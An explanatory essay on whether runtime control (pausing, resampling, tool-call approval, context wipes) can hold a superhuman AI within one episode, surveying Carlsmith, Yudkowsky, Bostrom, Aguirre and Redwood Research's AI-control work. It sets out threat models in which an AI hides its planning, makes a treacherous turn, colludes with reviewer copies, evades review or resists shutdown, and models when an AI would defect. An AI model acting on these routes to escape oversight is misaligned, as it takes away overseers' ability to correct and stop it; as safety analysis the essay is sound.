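# Whether runtime control can constrain a superhuman AI within a single episode

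## Runtime control, episodes and the problem of the first critical try

Runtime control is a developer's power over an AI model while the model runs. The developer decides when a run starts and how long it lasts, and can pause, slow or stop it, or wipe the text the model is working from. The developer can also discard an output and generate another, or hold an output back before it has any effect. Companies use this power every day over the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. AI safety researchers disagree about whether it would still constrain a model more capable than the people running it.

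Skeptics argue that a sufficiently capable model could work out its situation and do something irreversible before anyone used runtime controls. Others agree about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at all cognitive tasks, but not about moderately superhuman AI, which would beat the best people at many tasks. They think people with good tools could still recognise such a system's harmful plans in time. Both positions depend on the mechanics of how a model runs.

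### How an agent runs

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, which the model handles as an integer that indexes into its vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Software converts the input into tokens, the model samples new tokens, and software converts those back into text. Because the tokens arrive in sequence, a person or another program can read the output while the model is still producing it.

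A model becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the harness, reads its output and carries out some of it. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines the harness by four jobs: it mediates between what the model writes and what happens outside, keeps state from one model call to the next, constrains the choice of actions, and stores memory and records outside the model. An action here is any output that has an effect outside the model, such as an executed command or a sent message.

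Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. The model first writes a tool call, which is a request to the harness, in this case to print the file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model, which can then write another tool call or a message to the user. The loop repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens. The agent's tools determine what it can do during the loop. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the company's account of its Claude agents, a model without tools can read a receipt but cannot file it.

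Codex resends the full conversation with every request. The model therefore knows only what it learned in training and what the harness includes in its input. The context window limits the total number of tokens in one call, including the model's output. When a conversation grows too long, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represent it. One of those items is encrypted, and Bolin writes that it preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Liu lists opaque compaction as a risk of harness design because it can prevent auditors from seeing what happened to a session's history.

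### Where a developer can intervene

The earliest chance to intervene is partway through an output, before the text forms a complete command. A model computes only when software runs it to produce the next token, so pausing generation stops its thinking too. Slowing generation gives a reader or a monitoring program time to keep up. Stopping cuts off the rest of the output. Resampling discards the whole output and draws another from the same model on the same input. The new output may differ because sampling is random, and the model cannot later read the discarded text because it is not kept in the context.

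Between actions, the harness holds a complete request that it has not yet carried out. Liu asks, "Under what conditions may a proposed model action become an external action?" Rules can allow or deny whole classes of action. Hooks, small programs that run before or after a tool call, can require a second person's approval, and an isolated workspace can confine whatever does run. Every harness that Liu reviewed also limits how many times the loop can run. In Anthropic's own products, users can mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval, or blocked. Developers who build on its models have similar controls. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, they can interrupt or redirect a session while it runs and respond when it pauses for input. Anthropic's reference pages describe an "allow" or "deny" reply to a pending tool call, and an interrupt that stops either one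 named thread of work or every active thread in the session.

Holding an action back only causes delay, but stopping an agent after it has acted doesn't undo its earlier actions. Liu wants tools that can repeat an action without duplicating its effects, because retrying a step that was interrupted halfway can otherwise silently corrupt data. The developer can also control only what passes through the harness. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, but Bolin points out that tools from outside servers must enforce their own guardrails. Human approval is another weak point. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated requests, and it has added a mode in which they review the whole plan at the start and can still interrupt later. This is one way to address oversight scarcity, the problem that review takes too many resources to apply to every action, but it leaves most actions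 without individual review.

The developer has the most options after one episode ends and before the next begins. Ending a run and wiping its context returns the model to its starting state. The developer can then run it again on the same text, change the text, retrain the model, or leave it off. But this reset clears only the context. Many harnesses keep notes, project files and records of past runs on disk, and Liu warns that changes to such files can shape later behaviour. A developer who wants a fresh start has to clear those files as well, and resetting does not undo what the agent did to the outside world.

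Engineers call an agent *interruptible* if the people in charge of it can at any moment safely pause, redirect or halt it, or undo what it did, and the agent cannot tamper with these mechanisms. Halting the agent does not undo its actions, so someone with access to the affected systems has to repair them. To prevent tampering, the switch must sit outside the agent's own loop and have privileges the agent lacks.

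### Two meanings of "episode"

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), which examines whether AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *incentivized episode* is the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to care about results. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July, this span could be much shorter than six months but no longer, because later events could not have influenced how training changed the model. The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-looking unit the trainers choose to call an episode and give reward at the end of, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

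The period that trainers call an episode can be shorter than the period an agent learns to optimize over. Carlsmith describes an agent that each day either takes one unit of reward for itself or gives ten to the next day's agent. Trainers who treat each day as an episode might expect the agent to ignore tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues (2020), whose experiments Carlsmith discusses, found that whether it does depends on the training algorithm. Simple agents trained with one common method learned to take the reward. Those trained with another, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give to the next day's agent almost 90 percent of the time, even though Q-learning nominally disregards later episodes.

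An episode here is one continuous run of a model, from a fresh context until someone ends or wipes that context. This is what Carlsmith calls an intuitive episode, except that it also covers ordinary use, where there is no training or reward. Whoever runs the model sets the episode's boundaries, but these do not limit the model's goals. In Carlsmith's example, a model rewarded in training for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could end up with the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. Such a model might act in one episode to affect what happens long after it ends.

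### Control as a loop

Control requires more than a list of powers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that achieving them takes a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things that Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby developed in the 1940s and 1950s. A simple example is a thermostat, which reads the temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again.

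For a developer running an agent, sensing means reading its outputs, tool calls and logs. A person, a fixed rule or a monitoring model makes the decision, and the intervention is one of the powers already described. A stop button supplies only the intervention, so even one that works perfectly is useless if nobody notices that something is wrong.

Chin and colleagues stress that sensing is always partial, because almost no environment can be measured in full detail. They also draw on Conant and Ashby's theorem that a good regulator must have a good model of the thing it regulates. The decision-maker needs such a model to judge what an intervention will do, now and later. Both problems become more serious as the gap in ability grows. A developer may log every token an AI writes and still not understand what a plan is for. A control loop also takes time to complete, which causes oversight latency,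 the delay between a harmful action and an effective response to it.

### The first critical try

Most control loops work by correcting errors. A thermostat, for example, lets the room cool slightly before it acts, which does no harm. That becomes a problem when a single error would be final. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky restates his view that humanity gets only one real attempt at superintelligence.

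Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, argues that the phrase "first critical try" establishes less on its own than people tend to assume. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether the bottle contains deadly poison. The drinker could not learn from a mistake, but the mistake is extremely unlikely. People also sometimes get very hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by first working in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to learn from. And developers can still learn from failures short of catastrophe, such as by catching an AI in an attempt to take over. The worry therefore needs the further premise that developers will not learn enough from the low-stakes cases about the high-stakes one.

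Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point when an AI first has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. From then on, people can no longer rely on AIs being unable to do this, and the outcome depends on what the AI chooses. People will not necessarily know when this point arrives, and more critical tries may follow as developers build stronger systems. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that there may be no sharp threshold, only a series of systems with increasing odds of success.

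The advantage need not belong to a single AI. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for humans to lose power | Carlsmith's view of the prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over, without help from other AI agents | Feasible if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
| Coordination | A set of agents that can coordinate tries together | Harder, since people will probably need some AIs to hold others in check; cutting off coordination would help |
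| Short-term correlation | A set of agents seeks power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, since cutting off coordination does not prevent it |
| Long-term correlation | A set of agents seeks power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

The unilateral kind of advantage is most relevant to whether one episode could be enough, but a single agent can span many episodes. Carlsmith treats many running copies of a model as one agent when they share a lineage and work towards the same outcomes in the world. An agent could therefore have a unilateral advantage through a thousand episodes running at once, even if none of them would succeed alone.

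### One try into many

Runtime control might turn one critical try into many. If a developer can stop any run, wipe it and start again, a bad attempt need not be final. A 2025 essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog expresses a related hope that developers can catch and fix misalignment even without solving alignment. They would use many largely independent lines of defence, which the essay compares to the bumpers that keep a badly aimed bowling ball out of the gutter.

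Suppose that the controls catch each takeover attempt with probability *q*, independently of the others, and that any attempt they miss succeeds. The developer then sees an average of *q*/(1 − *q*) failed attempts before one succeeds. That is nine warnings if *q* is 0.9 and one if *q* is 0.5. If *q* is 0.1, there will usually be no warning, because the first attempt succeeds nine times out of ten. The benefit of repeated episodes therefore depends on how well the controls already work within a single episode, and it is small if they rarely catch an attempt.

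The assumption of independence could fail in either direction. After a caught attempt, the developer can study what happened and improve the controls, while a model with a wiped context remembers nothing of it. *q* might therefore rise. But an AI might make a treacherous turn, behaving well while weak and turning on its overseers once it expects to win. It would then make attempts only when *q* was low.

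Runtime control also does not remove the need to be right the first time. Carlsmith observes that anyone who relies on an AI being unable to do something, even if it tried, is making a critical try with respect to that claim. A developer who relies on the stop button is assuming that it will work on the first run in which it matters. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what a model can do inside a single run, from the first token of a fresh context until someone has seen enough to stop it.

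## The case that one episode is enough for a superhuman AI

### Advice from a faster mind

An early version of the skeptical case concerns a mind that can only give advice. Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, expected superhuman machines before long and thought that built-in rules or physical confinement would let people examine the machines' results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine themselves under house arrest, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that within a few years, as the prisoner experiences them, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

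At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives similar figures in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints. A digital copy of a human brain running 10,000 times faster than the original could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times the original speed it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

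But speed alone does not free the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment. The masters read its advice at their own speed, and nothing happens until they follow it. They could cut the data link at any point, but they see no reason to. The thought experiment also assumes that they let the prisoner think for years of its own time with a continuous memory. A developer could pause a language model or wipe its context long before then. Still, short episodes help only if the speed advantage is modest. In an hour-long episode, a mind running at fifty times human speed has about two days to think, and a mind running at a million times human speed has 114 years.

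Vinge called a mind that is only faster than a human's "weak superhumanity". He suspected that this was not the important kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Strong superhumanity would mean a mind that is also better.

### An AI that waits

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that testing an AI while it is weak may not reveal whether it is dangerous, because it could cooperate until it is strong enough to stop. He calls this the treacherous turn and sums up the pattern as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". In one of his scenarios, developers study a young AI in a sandbox and release it only if it cooperates and shows good judgement. Early on, greater intelligence makes the AI safer because it makes fewer mistakes, so its record improves and it does very well in the final tests. But an AI with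 goals that its developers would reject could produce the same record if it understood its position.

*Treacherous Turn*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, attributes the switch to two new abilities. The AI can now take what it previously had to trade for, and it can resist operators who try to shut it down or change its goals. Until it gains these abilities, it does better by cooperating.

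This kind of waiting does not require memory. Wiping the context between runs prevents a model from carrying a plan forward, but each new copy can still work out the same policy for itself, which is to behave well unless it judges that an attempt would succeed.

Bostrom divides the ways of controlling a superintelligence into limits on what it can do and methods for shaping what it wants. Runtime control is one of the limits, as are confinement and tripwires, which are tests that shut a system down if they detect signs of danger. Bostrom regards such limits as temporary aids at best. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a university seminar's diagram of the book's reasoning, goes further and concludes that shaping the AI's motives is "the only control method that has a chance" of averting a takeover. One of Bostrom's worries about confinement is that a confined AI is useful only if somebody reads its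 output, and a superintelligence might persuade that person to let it out.

### Outputs that people cannot check

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the bleakest version of the case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. Several concern whether holding an action back for review helps. Yudkowsky argues that people cannot mentally check every option a smarter system considers, or work out an output's consequences by reading it, since those depend on a world they only partly understand. And if people can foresee everything an AI's actions will do in some domain, he argues, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain.

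Yudkowsky gives the example that people in the thirteenth century could study an air conditioner's design and still not understand why the air came out cold, because it relies on physical laws they did not know. People also understand the human mind poorly, so he expects a superintelligence to be able to influence its overseers by means they would not understand even if they saw them. Such strategies would also undermine review by a second AI, because sufficiently advanced AIs could reach agreements with one another that people could not follow.

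In the essay, Yudkowsky limits this argument to more capable systems, writing that "AI-boxing can only work on relatively weak AGIs". People who defend runtime control for moderately superhuman AI could accept that claim but would disagree with him about how capable a system can be and still count as relatively weak.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks whether people could give a superintelligence sensible instructions, leaving aside whether it would follow them. It would probably have options that people could not have imagined. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer supposes that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. In one scenario the humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they farm them and release them beside ant colonies to spear them. Some ants die in the process. The ants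 could not have forbidden this in advance, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

In another scenario, the ants permit only actions they can recognise, which is roughly what a developer does by approving tool calls one at a time. The humans are allowed to steer an infected ant away from its colony but not to develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer doubts that even this rule would be safe, since the humans might steer ants towards anteaters to enjoy killing the anteaters at the last moment. The ants would recognise the steering but not its purpose, and someone who reviews an agent's actions one by one could similarly miss a plan.

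However, the comparison assumes an enormous gap in ability. Conitzer suspects that many people who propose alignment methods have a smaller gap in mind, and the ant scenarios cannot show how large the gap must be before reviewers fail.

### A chief executive at one fiftieth speed

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) argues that to have meaningful control of an AI, people must be able to understand what it is doing, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Runtime control lets them override the AI and shut it down. It also lets them set some boundaries, because a harness can block whole classes of action. But changing a model's goals usually takes retraining between runs, and pausing the AI does not make its plan easier to understand. A developer who can only override the AI or shut it down may not know which decisions to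 refuse.

Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, argues that control in this full sense is "essentially unattainable" over superintelligence. People trying to control it would face an opponent faster and more strategic than they are. Even if the AI were perfectly aligned, the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless. Competition and economic pressure also push developers to delegate more to AI and weaken their controls. He supports these claims with results from control theory and computer science, and with evidence that current AI systems strategically deceive people and resist shutdown.

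Control could fail without any hostility. In one analogy, a human chief executive experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company. Clark, in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter issue about the essay, writes that several working weeks pass each time the executive sleeps, and that well-meaning staff find ways to route decisions around the executive so that the company can run in real time. At that ratio, an eight-hour night is 400 hours of company time, or ten forty-hour weeks, and a question that takes the executive six minutes to answer delays the company by five hours.

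In a 2025 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *AI: Autonomous or controllable?*, Aguirre imagined a person who ran a thousand times faster than their boss and concluded that nobody could control them. Even a willing employee told to invent a fusion reactor would have to wait hours or days to learn whether it should produce 10 or 100 gigawatts, and would probably just decide. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre replaces the slow boss with a potted fern that answers one question a week.

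In the same interview, Aguirre concedes that a system that has to keep coming back for feedback runs at human speed, because it has to stop and wait. If someone must approve every action, the system stops whenever that person is away, like a company that stops when its chief executive goes to sleep. The speed advantage becomes decisive only once the developer drops that requirement.

Vinge and Yudkowsky make similar concessions. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a less able machine, and that competition would favour the unrestricted kind. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but that building one doesn't stop anyone else from building something dangerous. Part of the skeptical case is therefore a prediction that developers will not keep using strict control if it makes their machines less able. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that strict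 control would fail. The loss of control that Aguirre describes could also happen over many episodes, with no attack in any of them.

### The argument in steps

Together these texts suggest an argument about a single episode, although none of them states it in quite this form:

1. From its training and one context, the model infers that it is an AI under oversight, and roughly what its overseers can see and do.
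2. It plans without giving any warning that they recognise.
3. Its actions either pass review or take effect before anyone can respond.
4. At least one effect is impossible to undo and large enough to defeat later attempts at control.
5. So by the time the developer pauses the model, it is too late.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what people need in order to intervene: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. A model that hides its planning and acts fast deprives them of information and time. They could lose the means of stopping it even without any scheming by the model, because an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it.

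Yudkowsky makes the most direct argument that the model would infer its situation. Each bit of evidence can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the possible explanations, and Yudkowsky thinks an AI could learn far more from the same evidence than people do while staying within this limit. The same idea underlies the short story *That Alien Message*. Vinge and Bostrom assume the inference has already been made, since Vinge's prisoner knows about the masters and Bostrom's AI knows that it is weak.

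Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argue that a capable AI would hide its intentions, and Yudkowsky adds that it could hide how much it understood. That is not enough to show that its planning would go unnoticed, because a monitor can read the reasoning of a model that reasons in text. The planning would go unnoticed only if the text did not reveal it or if those reading the text did not understand it.

The claim about review has the most support. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Conitzer give reasons to think people could approve an output without understanding what it would do. Aguirre gives reasons to think an AI could act faster than people can review its actions, if the developer no longer holds it back.

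Bostrom and Yudkowsky each describe a mechanism for the irreversible effect. In a takeover scenario in *Superintelligence*, the AI prepares in secret until it is strong enough to strike openly, for example with weapons made by microscopic factories it has already spread around the world. In *AGI Ruin*, a sufficiently capable system with a moderately wide channel to the outside world finds a way to stop depending on human infrastructure. The example is also nanotechnology. People who do not know they are dealing with an AI help it make the technology, which then kills everyone at almost the same moment. Yudkowsky relies on earlier analyses of what physics allows and does not estimate how long the preparations would take. Vinge's story ends with the prisoner's release, and neither Conitzer nor Aguirre relies on a single irreversible act.

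The argument also depends on the AI having a motive, since a model might be capable of everything on the list and have no reason to do it. In Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an AI counts as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to takeover. That choice is rational only if the AI also sees a realistic chance of success.

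All four premises have to hold in the same episode. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 41 percent chance. Skeptics can reply that greater capability makes all four premises more likely, and that each could be close to certain for a sufficiently superior mind. This reply is strong for superintelligence but much weaker for a system that is only somewhat better than humans, since the failure of any one premise would be enough to save people.

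### Why drawing another output may not help

Resampling works well against rare behaviour. If a model makes a harmful choice in 1 percent of draws, the chance that three draws are all harmful is one in a million, and a single harmful output will probably stand out from the other two.

Resampling is less likely to stop a model that has concluded that now is the time to act. Each sample uses the same weights and the same input, so the model is likely to reach the same conclusion each time. Random sampling may change the wording of the output without changing the decision.

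| Chance that a single draw is harmful | All 3 draws harmful | All 10 draws harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

Even these figures overstate the benefit of resampling, because a harmless output among the ten is useful only if the developer can identify it. A developer who cannot tell the outputs apart and chooses one at random runs the same risk as one who drew only once. Resampling therefore helps only if harmful outputs are unusual enough to stand out or plain enough to recognise, and a treacherous turn by a superhuman planner might be neither. Changing the input or using a different model might break the agreement between draws, but that would no longer be resampling.

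### Evidence from earlier tries

Developers will have run weaker models an enormous number of times before the dangerous episode. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop training from human feedback, made this one of his main objections in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky tends to treat this as if it meant that people can learn nothing useful from the non-critical tries before it. For example, AIs may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to study and correct the problem. Christiano also expects training to discourage AIs from hiding their abilities, since developers are trying to produce systems that use them.

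Yudkowsky grants that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. But a weaker system never has to decide whether to attempt a real takeover. An AI first considers one seriously when it has a clear opportunity and expects to learn little by waiting another month. Developers can simulate that situation, but Yudkowsky expects that training against the simulation would produce patches that fail in the real one. A rough estimate of how much developers would miss assumes that deliberate deception appears about as early as a typical alignment problem. In that case, roughly half of all such problems will first appear after deception does, when some AIs may already be disguising them.

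A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety if unsafe models can imitate safe ones well. Suppose a developer gives a model a 50 percent chance of being safe and thinks 80 percent of unsafe models would imitate safe ones. If the imitation is perfect, tests can rule out only the unsafe models that do not imitate. Passing them raises the chance that the model is safe to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 56 percent, and no further test will raise it. If imitators instead have an independent 10 percent chance of failing each test, passing twenty tests raises the figure to 91 percent. Twenty variants of the same test would be much weaker evidence because their results would not be independent.

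So the skeptics' reply works only if every model with a motive to deceive, starting with the first, almost never slips. Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developer may retrain or replace it before its chance comes. Waiting makes sense only if the AI expects that chance soon or expects its successors to share its goals. An AI that acts too early gives its developers the evidence that Christiano hopes for.

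Christiano also complains that the AIs in these stories are far more capable than they would need to be. The first AI able to disempower humanity would presumably be only just able to do it. If it were much more capable, people must already have built less capable AIs without disaster, and could have some of those on their side. Aguirre expects any period in which AIs are only modestly superhuman to be short, because they would have several ways to improve themselves quickly. But during that period, people might still be able to recognise the AIs' plans in time.

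## The case that runtime control still works on moderately superhuman AI

The argument for relying on runtime control during that period builds on Bostrom's distinction between limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Carlsmith calls these option control and motivation control, respectively. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, illustrates a similar distinction with a hedge fund that fears its employees will leave with its trading strategies. The fund should hire people who care about working there, but also stop them from taking the strategies home on a USB stick.

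Runtime control is a form of option control. Pausing a model, drawing another output or refusing a tool call doesn't change the model's goals, so these measures can work even if its goals are bad. Carlsmith also separates oversight, which means noticing and responding to bad behaviour, from fixed barriers. A developer who reads each tool call before it runs is providing oversight, and one who cuts off a model's internet access is putting up a barrier.

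### Two kinds of superhuman strategy

Carlsmith thinks the main obstacle is that advanced AIs might use superhuman strategies. He uses the term both for plans that people could not have devised and for plans that people could not recognise as harmful while the AI carried them out. A plan can have either property without the other.

| | People could recognise the plan while it runs | People could not recognise it while it runs |
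|---|---|---|
| **People could have devised it** | They can block it in advance or stop it once it starts | They can block it only if they think of it beforehand |
| **People could not have devised it** | They cannot plan for it, but a reviewer can still stop it | They need better-than-human help to anticipate or catch it |

People may fail to recognise a plan they could have devised themselves. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one guarding a painting in a museum and the other trying to steal it. The guard could have thought of any of the thief's plans, but there are far too many to block, and most look innocent until it is too late to stop them.

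Plans that people could not have devised mainly weaken the barriers, because a developer cannot deliberately close a route that nobody has thought of. They weaken oversight less, because recognising a harmful plan is usually easier than inventing it. For example, someone who could not have invented a particular fraud may still recognise it when the payment request arrives.

Plans that people can't detect are much worse for runtime control, because nobody has a reason to refuse the tool call or press the stop button. Conitzer's ants were in this position when humans built anteater farms. The developer can still set limits that don't depend on detecting the plan, such as a short maximum run or a ban on whole classes of action. But stricter limits make the AI less useful, and it might find a way around them that nobody had considered.

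This is why the case for restriction weakens as AIs become more capable. Carlsmith thinks the problem of superhuman strategies would go away if people could detect every harmful plan available to an AI. Developers would still face scarce and slow oversight, AIs whose reasoning they cannot read, and AIs that work against the safety measures. They would also need something safe to do after refusing an action. In Carlsmith's extreme example, freezing an AI during a war could let the other side invade.

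Once an AI has plans that people cannot detect, its reviewers need superhuman abilities too. Developers might get these by combining people with AIs they can assume are not scheming, which Carlsmith calls trusted labour. He thinks oversight could then help a lot, even with a superintelligence. Without enough trusted labour, developers would have to use AIs that might be scheming, such as another copy of the model under review. Carlsmith calls this "an extremely dicey game", because the reviewer and the model might collude, and people might be unable to detect it.

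### The sweet spot

Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by focusing on AIs that are weaker but still very useful. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to greatly improve people's ability to handle the risks of AI, but could not realistically disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place.

Because the definition includes countermeasures, the same model could be inside the sweet spot at a company that reviews its actions and outside it at one that doesn't. Better countermeasures widen the sweet spot, and AIs can help build them, for example by finding and fixing security flaws in software. One strategy is to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, and use the AIs for safety research. Runtime control would be one of the countermeasures that allow this.

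Carlsmith doesn't assume that a sweet spot will exist. AIs might gain the ability to disempower humanity before they could help much with safety, or at about the same time. They might also learn to speed up AI development well before they learn to do useful safety research, and developers could then pass through the sweet spot too quickly to benefit from it. To stay there, developers would have to hold back from building stronger systems, and Carlsmith admits that plans to race ahead and brake at the last moment invite skepticism.

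Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AIs have a decisive strategic advantage. He expects that people will need some success at motivation control to enter it safely. He is therefore most hopeful about using option control to get help from earlier systems, including help making later ones trustworthy.

### Where supporters expect control to fail

Carlsmith's position is close to that of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that developed AI control, a research programme that includes runtime control among its tools. *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* describes the programme's aim as keeping people safe even if AIs are misaligned and scheming, because the AIs cannot subvert the safety measures.

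Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that control could substantially reduce the risk from the first AIs useful enough to transform the economy or research, but concedes that it "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs".

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, was more specific in a comment under Xu's post. He described three kinds of system that might matter. The first is about as smart as a decent software engineer and makes research and development ten times faster. The second outperforms top human scientists at nearly everything, though it may not be smarter than they are in a deeper sense. The third and most capable is slightly smarter than any human. Greenblatt, a leading supporter of control, thought it would probably be breaking down by the time AIs reached this third level, unless control turned out to be quite easy or developers did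 it very well. Many people would still call such systems moderately superhuman.

In a talk called *AI Control*, Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, roughly estimated the chance of scheming at 20 percent for AIs that could speed up AI research and development tenfold, and 35 percent for AIs that could make top human experts obsolete. For AIs built with a million times more effective compute than that (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), he estimated 55 percent. He said that his work "basically doesn't help at all" with this last group, which is also the one he thought most likely to scheme.

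Supporters therefore see control as a way to gain time and research labour. Greenblatt told the computer engineer Wei Dai in the same thread that developers could use the time to study very capable AIs directly and understand the risks better, and that they would give up less by delaying stronger ones. They could also use large amounts of AI labour to align an AI just capable enough to take over the remaining safety work from people. Greenblatt thought it would be difficult but not impossible to become about 95 percent confident in such an AI. Even without that confidence, he thought the work might make failure four times less likely.

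Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also proposes using controlled AI labour to prepare for this handover, but says the handover would be difficult to do well in a rush. Dai worried that it would never happen, because better control would make AI more profitable and speed up the race to develop it, leaving people trying to control increasingly intelligent AIs that they still did not trust. Greenblatt doubted that control research would speed up AI development much. He agreed that companies might use control as an excuse to build stronger systems, but expected them to find another excuse without it.

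### Why a partial restriction can matter

Restrictions can be useful even if they don't block every route to a takeover. Carlsmith argues that an AI turns against people when it prefers its best option for doing so to its best option for cooperating. Making a takeover attempt less likely to succeed can therefore lead the AI to cooperate instead.

A simple model illustrates this. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success if it defects, meaning that it tries to take power. Let *S*, *F* and *C* be the values it puts on success, failure and cooperation. The AI defects if

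*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*.

If the AI prefers success to failure, this means it defects when *p* is greater than (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*). With *S* = 100, *F* = 0 and *C* = 30, the threshold is 0.3. If *p* is 0.5, defecting is worth 50 to the AI, so it defects. If better oversight cuts *p* to 0.2, defecting is worth only 20, so the AI cooperates, even though a takeover attempt would still succeed one time in five.

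These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what values a real AI would assign. But lowering *p* can help even if the developer has no idea how much the AI values cooperation, because the AI becomes less likely to try and less likely to succeed. Suppose *S* and *F* stay the same and the developer thinks *C* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The chance that the AI tries is then *p*, and the chance that it tries and succeeds is *p*². Cutting *p* from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the risk of takeover from 25 percent to 4 percent. For a superintelligence, cutting *p* from 0.99 to 0.9 would reduce the risk only from 98 percent to 81 percent.

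The threshold also depends heavily on the AI's motives.

| What the AI values | *S* | *F* | *C* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 100 | 0 | 30 | 0.30 |
| It strongly dislikes what follows a failed attempt | 100 | −50 | 30 | 0.53 |
| It gets more of what it wants by cooperating | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0.60 |
| It gets almost nothing from cooperating | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 |
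| It values power enormously | 10,000 | 0 | 30 | 0.003 |

In the last two rows, cutting *p* from 0.5 to 0.2 would not change the AI's choice. An AI that wants as many resources as possible might be like this, since anything people could offer it would be small compared with what it could take.

The other half of option control is raising *C*, which Carlsmith calls rewarding cooperation. For example, a developer could promise to save a model's weights so that people can reward it later, once they better understand what it wants. Carlsmith thinks this works best on AIs that would be satisfied with modest resources and are too weak to seize the reward themselves. He is very wary of lowering *F* with threats or punishments, both for moral reasons and because conflicts in which powerful agents carry out threats could be extremely destructive.

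The model assumes that the AI compares outcomes on a single scale and judges *p* correctly. An overconfident AI might defect when *p* was 0.2, and would then fail four times out of five. An AI that refused to deceive anyone might not defect even at a high *p* if every route to power required deception.

The value of cooperating also includes what the AI expects to gain by waiting. Suppose cooperating now gives it a 60 percent chance of reaching a point where *p* is 0.9. Waiting is then worth at least 54, so the AI cooperates even if *p* is 0.5 today. This is the treacherous turn again. Restriction helps only if people use the delay to find out what the AI wants or to prevent the better opportunity.

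Finally, *p* has to cover everything the AI could try, including attempts by its copies. If ten copies each made an independent attempt with a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. It would be lower if the attempts came one after another, because the developer could shut down the remaining copies after catching the first.

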